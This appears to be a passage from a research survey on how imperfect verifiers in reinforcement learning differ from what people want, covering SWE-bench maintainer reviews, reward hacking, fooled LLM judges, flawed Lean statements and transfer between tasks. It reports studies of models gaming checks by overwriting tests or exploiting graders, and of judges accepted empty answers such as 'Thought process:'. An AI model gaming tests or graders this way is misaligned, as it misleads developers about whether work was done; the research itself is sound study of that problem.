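The experiments on imperfect critics treated one set of verdicts, such as a program's test results, as correct and then added errors. But those verdicts are a substitute for what people want. Developers run tests because they want working software that they can maintain, but a check can be exact about what it tests and still reward work that its users would reject.

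### Tests and mergeable code

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a model receives the code from before the fix, along with users' descriptions of the problem, and writes a patch. The grader then runs two sets of tests. The first set should fail before the fix and pass after it. The second should pass both times, and checks that the patch has not broken anything the tests cover.

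*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, compares this grader with the projects' maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it into main means adopting it.) METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches, which five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 had written for 95 of the problems. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI, and asked them to overlook missing tests, which a project would normally require.

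Maintainers disagree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

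Some rejections were about code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the patch broke other code or did not solve the problem. Better tests could have caught many of the serious faults, but a test of behaviour cannot show that working code is hard to read.

METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the time a person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

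| Model | Time horizon judged by tests | Time horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The individual figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. METR trusts the overall gap but not the apparent difference in the rate of progress, because that difference depends on the models included. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would revise a patch after comments. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and newer models may do better.

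METR found few cases of the opposite error. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. Tests in other benchmarks can be much too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests failed working solutions for lacking details that the instructions never mentioned, while others checked so little of the requested feature that they passed incomplete solutions.

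The best score on that benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

### Passing tests without doing the work

METR's maintainers were judging attempts that appeared honest, but a model can also pass by reward hacking, for example by writing code that works only on the tested inputs or by altering the tests. Gupta and Joshi collect measurements of how often this happens. In a 2026 benchmark by Thaman, 13 frontier models used tools to complete tasks graded by a script. Depending on the model, they exploited the grader in 0% to 22.3% of cases. Making the graders harder to exploit cut the rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed as many tasks as before.

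Other figures measure how often tests can be exploited, rather than how often models exploit them. Rajan (2026) had a program search for wrong patches that would pass. It found one for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and for 18.4% with a single try. An ordinary model isn't told to search for such patches, but reinforcement learning reinforces any that it happens to produce. An automated process fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. However, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the project's own correct solution.

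Training can make an occasional exploit frequent. Khalifa and colleagues gave small models a task in which they could overwrite the tests, and two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers also trained six models on another model's examples, 1.2% of which contained hacking, and then applied reinforcement learning. Two of the six soon started hacking, and their performance on the actual task collapsed. Removing the examples that had passed the tests without solving the task prevented this.

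To reduce hacking, Wu and Tang identified a pattern of activity inside the model that accompanies shortcuts, then reduced the advantage of outputs that showed it during training. This cut Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised its real success rate on programming problems from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the pattern only after training, when the model was in use, left the hacking rate at 72.3%.

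The training results come from small models on simple tasks. Gupta and Joshi found no published study of how verifier errors affect training on long agentic coding tasks, where an agent edits files and runs commands by itself. The evidence for such tasks comes from audits of the graders.

### Answer keys and unexpected formats

Even for mathematics questions with a short final answer, the checker has to recognise the answer in whatever form the policy writes it. Xin (2026) tested this in *Where the Verifier Fails* by rewriting 4,990 correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning. Four common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two configurations of the same software disagreed on half of them. With the default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop could make a correct answer fail.

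One checker also accepted wrong answers because it ignored differences of up to one part in 10,000. It rejected 9,000 when the answer was 9,001, but accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. Its results on small numbers would not reveal this error.

Xin's rewritten answers are not a sample of what models produce, but *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on real model outputs. More than 99% of the answers a checker accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They rejected a larger share when stronger models wrote the answers, because the hard problems that only those models solve tend to have complicated answers. On general science questions, they rejected over 40% of correct answers.

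Wrongly rejected answers make up a larger share of the rejections than of the correct answers. If a policy is right 70% of the time and the checker rejects 14% of its correct answers along with all of its wrong ones, about a quarter of the rejections are mistakes. *TinyV* (2025) reports an even higher share, 38.5%, from an audit of 226,000 rejected answers. The most common cause was ordinary language in either the model's answer or the answer key.

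Many questions don't have an answer that a rule can check. In an early version of their paper, Su and colleagues examined Chinese exam questions and found that only 60.3% of mathematics problems and 45.4% of college questions across many subjects had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify. The reference answers in their school mathematics data averaged 34 to 54 words, versus about one word in the standard benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. Those benchmarks therefore make mathematics look easier to check than it is in school exams.

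A language model can compare longer answers, but it may accept a response that contains no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judging models the question, the correct answer and a response with no answer in it, such as a colon or the words "Thought process:". Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted such responses 81% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15% and OpenAI's o1 6%. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking the majority of several verdicts, did not reliably prevent this.

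Huang and colleagues got a very different result for the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which accepted only about 1% of their deceptive answers. The two groups used different phrases and prompts, and Zhao and colleagues found that judges were much harder to fool when the prompt left out the question. A judge's error rate therefore applies only to a particular model and prompt, and a developer who changes the prompt has to measure it again.

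Training a judge to reject empty phrases also helps. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from model answers, all labelled as wrong, to a judge's 160,000 ordinary training examples. The new judge almost never accepted the empty phrases and still agreed closely with human verdicts on ordinary answers. The researchers did not test it against a policy that was learning to fool it.

### What a formal proof establishes

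A proof checker such as Lean avoids the problem of wording because it compares a precise proof with a precise statement, but somebody still has to write the statement. In November 2025, Harmonic's system Aristotle proved problem 124 in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem first had to confirm the formal statement.

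The statement was weaker than the one Erdős had intended. According to a passage quoted on Hacker News, Erdős had published the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them, and without it the problem followed from a known result. A faithful translation of either of those two papers would have had the same flaw. Lean correctly verified the proof, but the intended problem was still open.

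*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) checked five collections of Lean problems for such faults. Its automatic tools raised 4,833 warnings across 13 released versions, which contain about 10,000 statements in all. In 398 cases the tools proved a fault, such as a false statement or contradictory assumptions. Half of the proven faults came from one collection that used unsound axioms, which a prover could cite instead of proving anything. The versions overlap and many warnings are false alarms, so these counts do not give an error rate.

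Many of the warnings concerned Lean's conventions. Lean defines 2 divided by 0 as 0, and for non-negative whole numbers it also defines 2 − 3 as 0. A formula copied from a textbook may therefore mean something different in Lean. In another case, a statement was meant to say that $N$ is the shortest period of a repeating sequence. It assumed that the sequence does not repeat with any smaller period, but did not exclude zero. Every sequence repeats with period zero, so the assumptions contradicted each other and anything could be proved from them.

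Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. A statement that is weaker than intended is easier to prove, which inflates the score.

The checking software can also have bugs. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, one command could report success without producing a properly checked proof. At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, depended on this bug.

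How much a mismatch matters depends on the purpose. Mistranslated problems did little harm in AlphaProof's training, but a proof of a mistranslated problem does not settle the original question. Language models can help find mismatches, but people have to check their warnings. On a set of 92 problems, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known faults, but only 24% of its warnings were right.

Confirming a statement still usually takes far less work than reading the proof. That is why Lean has been so useful for 2026 results, including some of the 17 solutions to the 68 open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

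### Why imperfect checks can still be good enough

Defenders of exact checks can accept most of this evidence. They reply that developers can improve the checks, and that training doesn't need perfect ones.

The simplest improvement is to add more tests. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding the tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80-fold lowered models' measured success by up to 19% to 29%, because the original tests had accepted many faulty programs. Developers can also focus on fixing the worst tests. Zhang (2026) sampled 16 programs per task to predict where lenient tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half the problem.

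Zhang's study also gives some reason to think that lenient tests do limited damage. The lenient tests raised the training score by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on separate, stricter tests by only 0.2, and the share of wrong programs they accepted did not grow over 800 steps. The experiments on systematic errors showed that a loophole does the most harm when the policy can learn to trigger it, and in Zhang's study the policy apparently did not learn to exploit the lenient tests.

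The policy can neither read nor alter hidden tests, so it is harder for it to tailor code to particular test cases. If training scores rise and scores on the hidden tests do not, the developer knows something is wrong. But hidden tests need clear instructions. Many of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro arose because hidden tests enforced requirements that the instructions didn't mention.

Human review of a sample can catch faults that the tests miss. If 5% of the accepted outputs are bad in a way that reviewers recognise, 60 randomly chosen outputs have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one in a thousand is bad, reviewers need about 3,000 outputs for the same chance. Sampling therefore finds common faults much more easily than rare ones. But a fault that training reinforces will become common, so developers who keep sampling will find it more easily.

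Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a developer sees during training is not, in general, enough to identify the wrong answers that a verifier accepts, so some outside review is necessary. Audits can supply the missing information. The paper's correction uses audit feedback to make these wrong answers less likely and correct answers more likely, provided that the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward for the wrong answers.

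Imperfect checks can produce large gains. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a rule-based checker, and its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 41.0 to 55.0. In a second run, a small language model rechecked the answers that the rules rejected. The score reached 57.3, and training took about a quarter longer. Some of the first gain may not come from the checker, since Qwen models can improve on such tests even with random rewards. The extra 2.3 points are better evidence that the checker's accuracy matters, because both runs started from the same model.

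But a more accurate judge did not always help. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model to recognise more correct answers. The fine-tuned judge did better on a fixed test set, but after about 450 training steps the policy learned to fool it with a single bracket or gibberish. The best score in that run was 55.6. A judge that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning showed no sign of being exploited.

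These remedies work best when the check is designed to measure the right thing but gets some cases wrong. They help less with qualities that no check measures. For example, more tests of behaviour will not make a policy write readable code. A developer could use a language model to score readability, but the reward would then depend on a learned critic, with all its weaknesses.

### How far the check lies from the goal

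The examples differ in how much of the goal the check leaves out.

| Work | What the check establishes | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | who won | nothing, if the aim is to win |
| Formal proof | the proof fits the formal statement | whether the statement is the intended one, and whether the proof helps anyone understand it |
| Short-answer mathematics | the final answer matches the key | sound reasoning, and correct answers in another form |
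| Software with tests | the program works on the tested inputs | behaviour on other inputs, readable code, fit with the rest of the project |
| Longer answers with a reference | a model considers the two answers equivalent | good answers unlike the reference, and anything the judge misreads |

In games, exact checks come closest to measuring what people want, because the rules define success. They come nearly as close in searches for a mathematical object with a stated property, such as the smallest hexagon that holds 11 others, and in formal proofs of short statements that use standard definitions. Proofs about software can be checked just as exactly, but users rarely write down every property they care about.

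How closely exact checks match what people want also depends on who will use the result and how. A few tests may cover nearly everything that matters in a script someone will run once on known data, but they cover much less of what matters in a library other people must maintain for ten years.

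## Do skills learned on checkable tasks carry over? Controlled experiments

Only some of the tasks people want models to do can be checked exactly, so it matters a lot whether a policy trained on those tasks also improves at the others. The most direct way to find out is to train copies of one model on different kinds of task, keep everything else the same, and test each copy on every kind.

### Mathematics and conversation

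Yin and colleagues ran the best-controlled experiment of this kind. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model not yet trained as an assistant, and varied only the prompts and the reward. Each copy made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts with the same PPO settings. Its prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many academic subjects, or ordinary requests such as finding a cheap hotel in Hong Kong. Its reward came either from a verifier that checked only the final answer or from a reward model that scored the whole response without a reference answer.

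The tests included MATH-500, HumanEval's programming problems, and AlpacaEval 2. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares each response to an everyday request with GPT-4 Turbo's response, and the win rate is corrected for response length.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | none | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
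| Many subjects | verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Half mathematics, half conversation | reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Conversation | reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The trained copies all scored within about two points of each other on MATH-500, roughly the difference between two runs of the same setup. On AlpacaEval 2, the best copy scored twice as high as the worst. Copies trained on conversation improved almost as much at mathematics as copies trained on mathematics did, and much more at conversation.

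About 4.4% of the conversation prompts, or some 220, concerned mathematics, and Rahman and colleagues had obtained large gains from as few as eight problems. Training with the verifier also kept a small lead on the hardest contest problems, with 14.3% against 11.7% on recent AIME papers.

Reasoning errors on MATH-500 fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%. Formatting errors were below 2% even before training, so better formatting does not explain the gains in mathematics. However, the experiment did not include a run with random rewards, which have raised another Qwen model's MATH-500 scores.

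### Why more verifiable prompts did not help

Training with a verifier raised the conversation score from 4.3% to 29.9%, but the score soon levelled off. The copy trained on mathematics scored 27.2% after five passes through its prompts, 29.7% after ten and 29.9% after fifteen. The copy trained on conversation scored 42.4%, 45.1% and 61.2% at the same points. Yin and colleagues also tested General-Reasoner-4B, a model of the same size whose developers had trained it with a verifier on 230,000 questions from many subjects. It scored 30.3% after training on 46 times as many prompts.

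The likely reason is that the verifier checks only the final answer, so a clear response gets the same reward as a muddled one with the same answer. Training on more questions gives the policy more information about which answers are correct, but none about what makes a response clear, complete or suited to the person who asked. Conversation therefore stops improving once the policy has learned the skills that good conversation shares with answering correctly.

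The runs on questions from many subjects support this explanation. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on the same prompts raised the AlpacaEval score by 12.7 points and changed each mathematics score by at most 1.5. On mathematics prompts, the same replacement added only 4.4 points to the AlpacaEval score, probably because correct solutions to a contest problem differ less in ways that matter to a reader. To improve at conversation, a policy needs both a critic that rewards conversational quality and prompts whose answers can differ in that quality.

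Much of the early gain may have come from learning to finish an answer. On Arena-Hard, a second test of conversation, a quarter of the base model's responses hit the length limit. After training on mathematics with the verifier, 3.2% did. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation. Training with the verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8% to about 23%, while training with the reward model on conversation prompts raised it to 35.1%.

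A model judged all these conversations, and it may share biases with the reward model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as a second judge, every score was lower. The copy trained on conversation scored 21.9% and the one trained on mathematics with a verifier scored 8.9%, so the gap shrank from 31 points to 13, but the order stayed the same. The copy trained on conversation also stayed ahead on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. These checks make it unlikely that the result comes from one judge's biases, but they can't rule out a bias that all these models share.

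Developers usually train with both kinds of reward, so experiments that apply one after the other are also useful. After training on conversation, a further stage of mathematics with the verifier lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%, whereas a further stage on questions from many subjects lowered it by less than a point. When mathematics came first and conversation second, the model reached 83.2% on MATH-500 but only 48.8% on AlpacaEval. A verifier does not penalise a policy for losing qualities that the verifier does not measure, and training on a narrow range of tasks seems to put those qualities at more risk than training on a varied range.

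### From mathematics to law and medicine

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, asked whether the gains extend to other fields. They first compared 18 published models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the fields each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

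Results varied widely between models. Three models lost more than 20 points outside their training fields, and eight got worse even within them. The median change was a gain of 1.7 points within those fields and a loss of 2.5 outside them, so a few extreme cases do not account for the whole difference. But the developers used different data, algorithms and starting models, any of which could have affected the results.

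Hu and colleagues therefore trained three models from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They trained each on 40,000 problems from a single area: mathematics, code, or questions that depend on knowledge. Mathematics training improved performance on code, but the mathematics and code models both got worse at law, finance and medicine. The mathematics model gained 3.1 points in its own area and lost 1.8 elsewhere, and the gap between these two changes grew during training before levelling off.

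The researchers conclude that skills carry over between tasks with similar patterns of reasoning. This is harder to judge because their model trained on knowledge questions got worse at them and better at mathematics. If direct training didn't help in law and medicine, we should not expect training in mathematics to help there either. The obstacle may have been that such a small model contained too little information about those fields. The result also differed for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere after mathematics training.

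Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They tested more than 20 published reasoning models and found that success in mathematics often failed to carry over to other tasks, but carried over better in models trained with reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate solutions. To test this directly, they trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions (supervised fine-tuning), and the other used reinforcement learning with an answer key. Each score below is an average over four tests.

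| Kind of test | Before training | Fine-tuned on solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both methods improved other kinds of reasoning, but fine-tuning more than halved the scores on simpler tasks. The fine-tuned model scored 1.7% and 2.3% on two of those tasks. Scores that low suggest it often failed to answer in the expected form, so it may have lost less ability than the average implies.

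Reinforcement learning probably does less damage because the policy learns from its own outputs. Each update makes some things the model already writes more likely than others, whereas fine-tuning trains it to reproduce another model's wording. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's token probabilities much less than fine-tuning did. They also found that on the simpler tasks, both methods shifted the model's internal representations by almost the same amount (36.9 and 38.2), so this shift can't explain a 32-point difference in scores.

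Two studies found similar transfer between checkable tasks. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models that learned to find counterexamples also improved on standard mathematics tests, and they improved during reinforcement learning rather than during the imitation stage before it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examined transfer among mathematics, code, database queries and general reasoning. Training on one area raised the guaranteed minimum accuracy in another for nine of the twelve possible pairings. Mathematics helped the other areas most and benefited least from them.

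All the tests in this group, including those in law and medicine, have answer keys or automatic checks. They measure whether skills carry over from one subject to another, but provide little evidence about work that has no agreed test of success.

### From games to mathematics

Games allow a stricter test of transfer because they require so little knowledge of other subjects. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a simple negotiation game. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the self-play included no mathematics problems. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its average only to 39.7%. Training against an opponent that moved at random brought no improvement, so this is probably not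 another case of gains from uninformative rewards.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 to look for three ways of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training on games, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which is expected because few mathematics problems call for it. These counts are consistent with the model carrying general methods over from games, but they do not show how much each method contributed to the higher scores.

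*Stratagem* (2026) argues that ordinary self-play mostly teaches tricks specific to each game, and proposes extra reward for reasoning that would be useful elsewhere. Another remedy is to use more games. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 new games and checked each by having a second model program the same rules independently. Together with the three original games, these made 29 game families, and scores on 13 reasoning tests rose with the number of families.

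However, most of the gain in *GameSmith* came from imitating a 32-billion-parameter teacher model. Training on the teacher's play raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 45.5% to 62.5%, and self-play then added 2.4 points. Imitating the same teacher on ordinary reasoning problems gave 60.8%, so the games were slightly better training material, but most of the gain didn't require them.

### Gains depend on the starting model

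The experiments that found more transfer mostly started with models that had only been pretrained, while those that found less mostly started with models that had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length.

| Training | Tested on | Gain for a base model | Gain for an already tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a verifier (Yin and colleagues) | conversation | +25.6 | +2.5 |
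| Three games (Liu and colleagues) | mathematics and other reasoning | +10.5 | +1.4 to +2.0 |
| Mathematics with a verifier (Huan and colleagues; Hu and colleagues) | tasks outside mathematics | +7.5 to +20.8 | −1.8 to +1.4 |

The rows compare models of different sizes and families, and the last row combines two studies with different tests, so this is only a pattern. A simple explanation is that a base model was trained on many good answers but does not reliably produce them. Almost any sensible reward teaches it to stay on the question, reason before answering and stop when it has finished, which a tuned model has already learned to do. These improvements raise the base model's scores on every test.

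On this reading, much of what looks like transfer is the release of abilities from pretraining, a possibility that also runs through the dispute over whether verifiers teach models anything new. It would explain why conversation prompts worked so well for mathematics. With just 1,000 of them, Yin and colleagues' base model reached 76.4% on MATH-500, and five times as many added only 2.8 points. Its AlpacaEval score meanwhile rose from 34.8% to 61.2%. (The larger sets also had more training steps, so the extra prompts may not deserve all the credit.)

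Companies that build frontier models apply most of their reinforcement learning to models that can already converse and reason, so the right-hand column is more relevant to them, and its gains are small.

### Agents and larger models

Agents, which act over many steps and use tools, show both losses and gains. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one simulated environment at a time and tested it in three others. The four environments were a shopping website, household chores, laboratory experiments and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. As the model improved in its training environment, it tended to get worse in the others.

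Similarity between environments did not reliably predict how well skills carried over. Training on Sokoban left the model better at laboratory tasks than training on household chores did, even though the chores closely resemble the laboratory tasks. Skills carried over better from environments that presented more information at each step and required more planning. Four environments are too few to establish a correlation, but the researchers also experimented with adding irrelevant details to what the model saw during training. This consistently improved its results in other environments. So did having it reason step by step during training, even when that didn't help in the training environment.

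The largest experiment used a much more capable model and found substantial gains. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a coding model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. The reward was the share of hidden checks the work passed, or zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. Scores rose on all six outside benchmarks. On one, which requires building complete systems that might take experts up to 400 hours, the model solved five of 20 tasks, up from one before training.

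The researchers then compared the model's work before and after training. Before training, most of its failed attempts on one benchmark came close to passing, and the median one passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. On the tasks it newly solved, the trained model kept track of every requirement, tested what the instructions asked for instead of what it had built, and avoided breaking existing features. It also found ways to check its work when no check was provided. When it had to write a decompression program without sample files, it first wrote a compressor to make some.

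Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model carried over "a way of finishing work" rather than knowledge of particular subjects. They work at Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks. They ran each benchmark only once, but the pooled improvement is too large to be chance. However, every test was a coding task with automatic checks. Their closest evidence on transfer between kinds of work is from an earlier project, where training on office tasks raised a model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%.

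### Habits and standards

The experimental results differ for two kinds of skill that might carry over, reasoning habits and standards. A reasoning habit is a way of working, such as splitting a problem into cases, rereading the instructions or testing a result before handing it in. A standard is a sense of which finished work is better, such as which of two explanations is clearer or which of two questions is more worth asking.

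Training with a verifier can reinforce habits that the verifier doesn't measure. A policy that checks its arithmetic gets more answers right, so training reinforces checking, which is also useful for tasks such as budgeting. But the policy learns to meet a standard this way only if meeting it changes the verifier's verdict. Kimi's care with requirements earned reward because the hidden tests covered those requirements. An answer key doesn't reward a policy for asking important questions, because someone else chose the questions.

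Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, came close to training habits alone. Their reward ignores both the answer and whether the reasoning is true. A program groups the steps of a model's reasoning into kinds, such as planning, calculating and checking, and links two kinds when one directly follows the other. The reward is

$$\frac{C}{2} + \frac{1}{1+L},$$

where $C$ measures how often two kinds linked to the same third kind are also linked to each other, and $L$ is the average number of links between one kind and another. Reasoning that moves freely among several kinds of step scores well, and a long chain that never returns to an earlier kind scores badly.

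With this reward and open-ended prompts, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 29.9 to 40.3 on WildBench, a set of real user requests for which a model scores the responses, while writing shorter responses. On mathematics, the method did about as well as training with an answer key. The reward contained no standards for judging a response, so better-organised thinking apparently helped the model apply standards it already had. However, a policy could earn the full reward without thinking well, by cycling through three kinds of step, even if every step were false.

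*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) reports that long reasoning learned with a verifier on mathematics and code does not carry over well to open-ended tasks such as outlining an essay or planning meals. Training models to reason about ordinary requests, with a reward model scoring their responses, worked much better. A Llama base model trained this way on 7,000 prompts outperformed the version that Meta had tuned on more than 25 million examples. Thinking before answering helped with both kinds of work, but for open-ended tasks the policy had to be trained with a critic that could judge open-ended responses.

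Choosing a research direction requires both good habits and good standards for judging which questions matter. A policy with good habits would list the options, estimate the time and resources each would take, and look for reasons why its preferred option might fail, but it could do all this carefully and still pick a question whose answer nobody needs. An optimist could reply that pretraining included a lot of writing by good scientists, so the model may already have suitable standards, and better habits would help it use them.

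None of these experiments tests that reply. Their open-ended tasks are mostly everyday requests, for which pretraining data contains many good examples and a judging model can give a plausible verdict in seconds. Apart from Kimi, the models trained in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and Yin and colleagues' main runs each took about three hours on eight processors. Longer training could widen the gap between practised and unpractised skills, as it did within Hu and colleagues' runs. A wider range of tasks could narrow it, as more families of games did in *GameSmith*. Frontier developers are increasing both at once, so small experiments that vary one at a time cannot predict the combined effect.

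## Are frontier models improving on tasks that are hard to judge?

In 2026 several researchers tested frontier models on hard-to-judge work. They broadly agreed that the models are worse at it than at mathematics and code, but disagreed about whether the gap is narrowing.

### A twentyfold gap

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that this horizon was about 20 times as long on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's own tasks, and he thought more than 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected it to be about four times as long. His estimate, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, covers only tasks that need no new ideas. On a random sample of AI companies' internal tasks, he thought the horizon was a half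 to a third as long as on METR's.

His evidence includes two software projects that would take people years. After he spent an hour or two writing instructions, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. The factor of 20 is very rough because it is one experienced person's estimate from a handful of demonstrations.

Greenblatt explains the gap by saying that easy checking helps developers train the model and also helps the model while it works. An agent can write tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat this for as long as its budget lasts, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project.

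Self-checking could greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and any mistake it doesn't repair ruins the task. If it repairs none, it has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. If it catches and repairs 95% of its mistakes, it has the same chance on a task of almost 1,400 steps, 20 times as long. Raising that to 97.5% would double the length. Greenblatt likewise expects each doubling of the horizon on these tasks to be easier than the last.

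He ranks tasks by who can check them. Models do best when they can check their own work, worse when only the developer can check it (as with a contest question whose answer key the model never sees), and worst when nobody can check it easily. He thinks the first drop is much larger than the second. If so, much of the gap comes from what a model can test while it works, and less of it comes from the critic used in training.

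One reply is that software that is easy to check is often also easy to divide up. A program with 500 separate features may take a person years, but an agent can treat it as 500 short tasks. A long horizon on such work is therefore weak evidence of ability on tasks that someone has to think through as a whole. Greenblatt partly agrees, noting that much software consists of many separate pieces and that programs built around difficult algorithms are harder to write step by step.

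One of his own trials partly separates the two explanations. He asked agents to improve an AI system that was already well optimised, a task that was easy to check but hard to break into pieces. The agents made as much progress as a strong human professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Easy checking was not enough here, though AI has since proved famous theorems that also needed new ideas.

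Greenblatt also thinks models have poor taste, meaning poor instincts about choices that are not straightforward, and that their taste is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to act as agents. He tentatively suggests that this is because taste comes mostly from pretraining, or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and carries over poorly between fields. He guesses that pretraining progresses two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

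### A lower curve or a later one

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in June 2026 that hard-to-judge skills will follow a lower curve than checkable ones. Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, was more optimistic in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (December 2026), arguing that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He thinks models are only a couple of years behind on harder-to-judge tasks and are improving fast, though perhaps more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

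These positions are closer than they look, because a large gap in time horizon can amount to a short delay. Greenblatt estimates that METR's time horizon doubled about every three and a half months in 2025. At that pace, a skill with a horizon 20 times shorter is about 15 months behind, and one with a horizon 100 times shorter is nearly two years behind.

The growth rates matter more than the current gap. If both kinds of skill double every three and a half months, the gap stays at a factor of 20 and the delay stays at 15 months. If the hard-to-judge skill takes two and a half times as long to double, the gap grows to a factor of about 350 in two years. Even then, the hard-to-judge skill improves nearly sevenfold over those two years, so Todd could be right that progress is fast even if Ord is right that the curve is lower.

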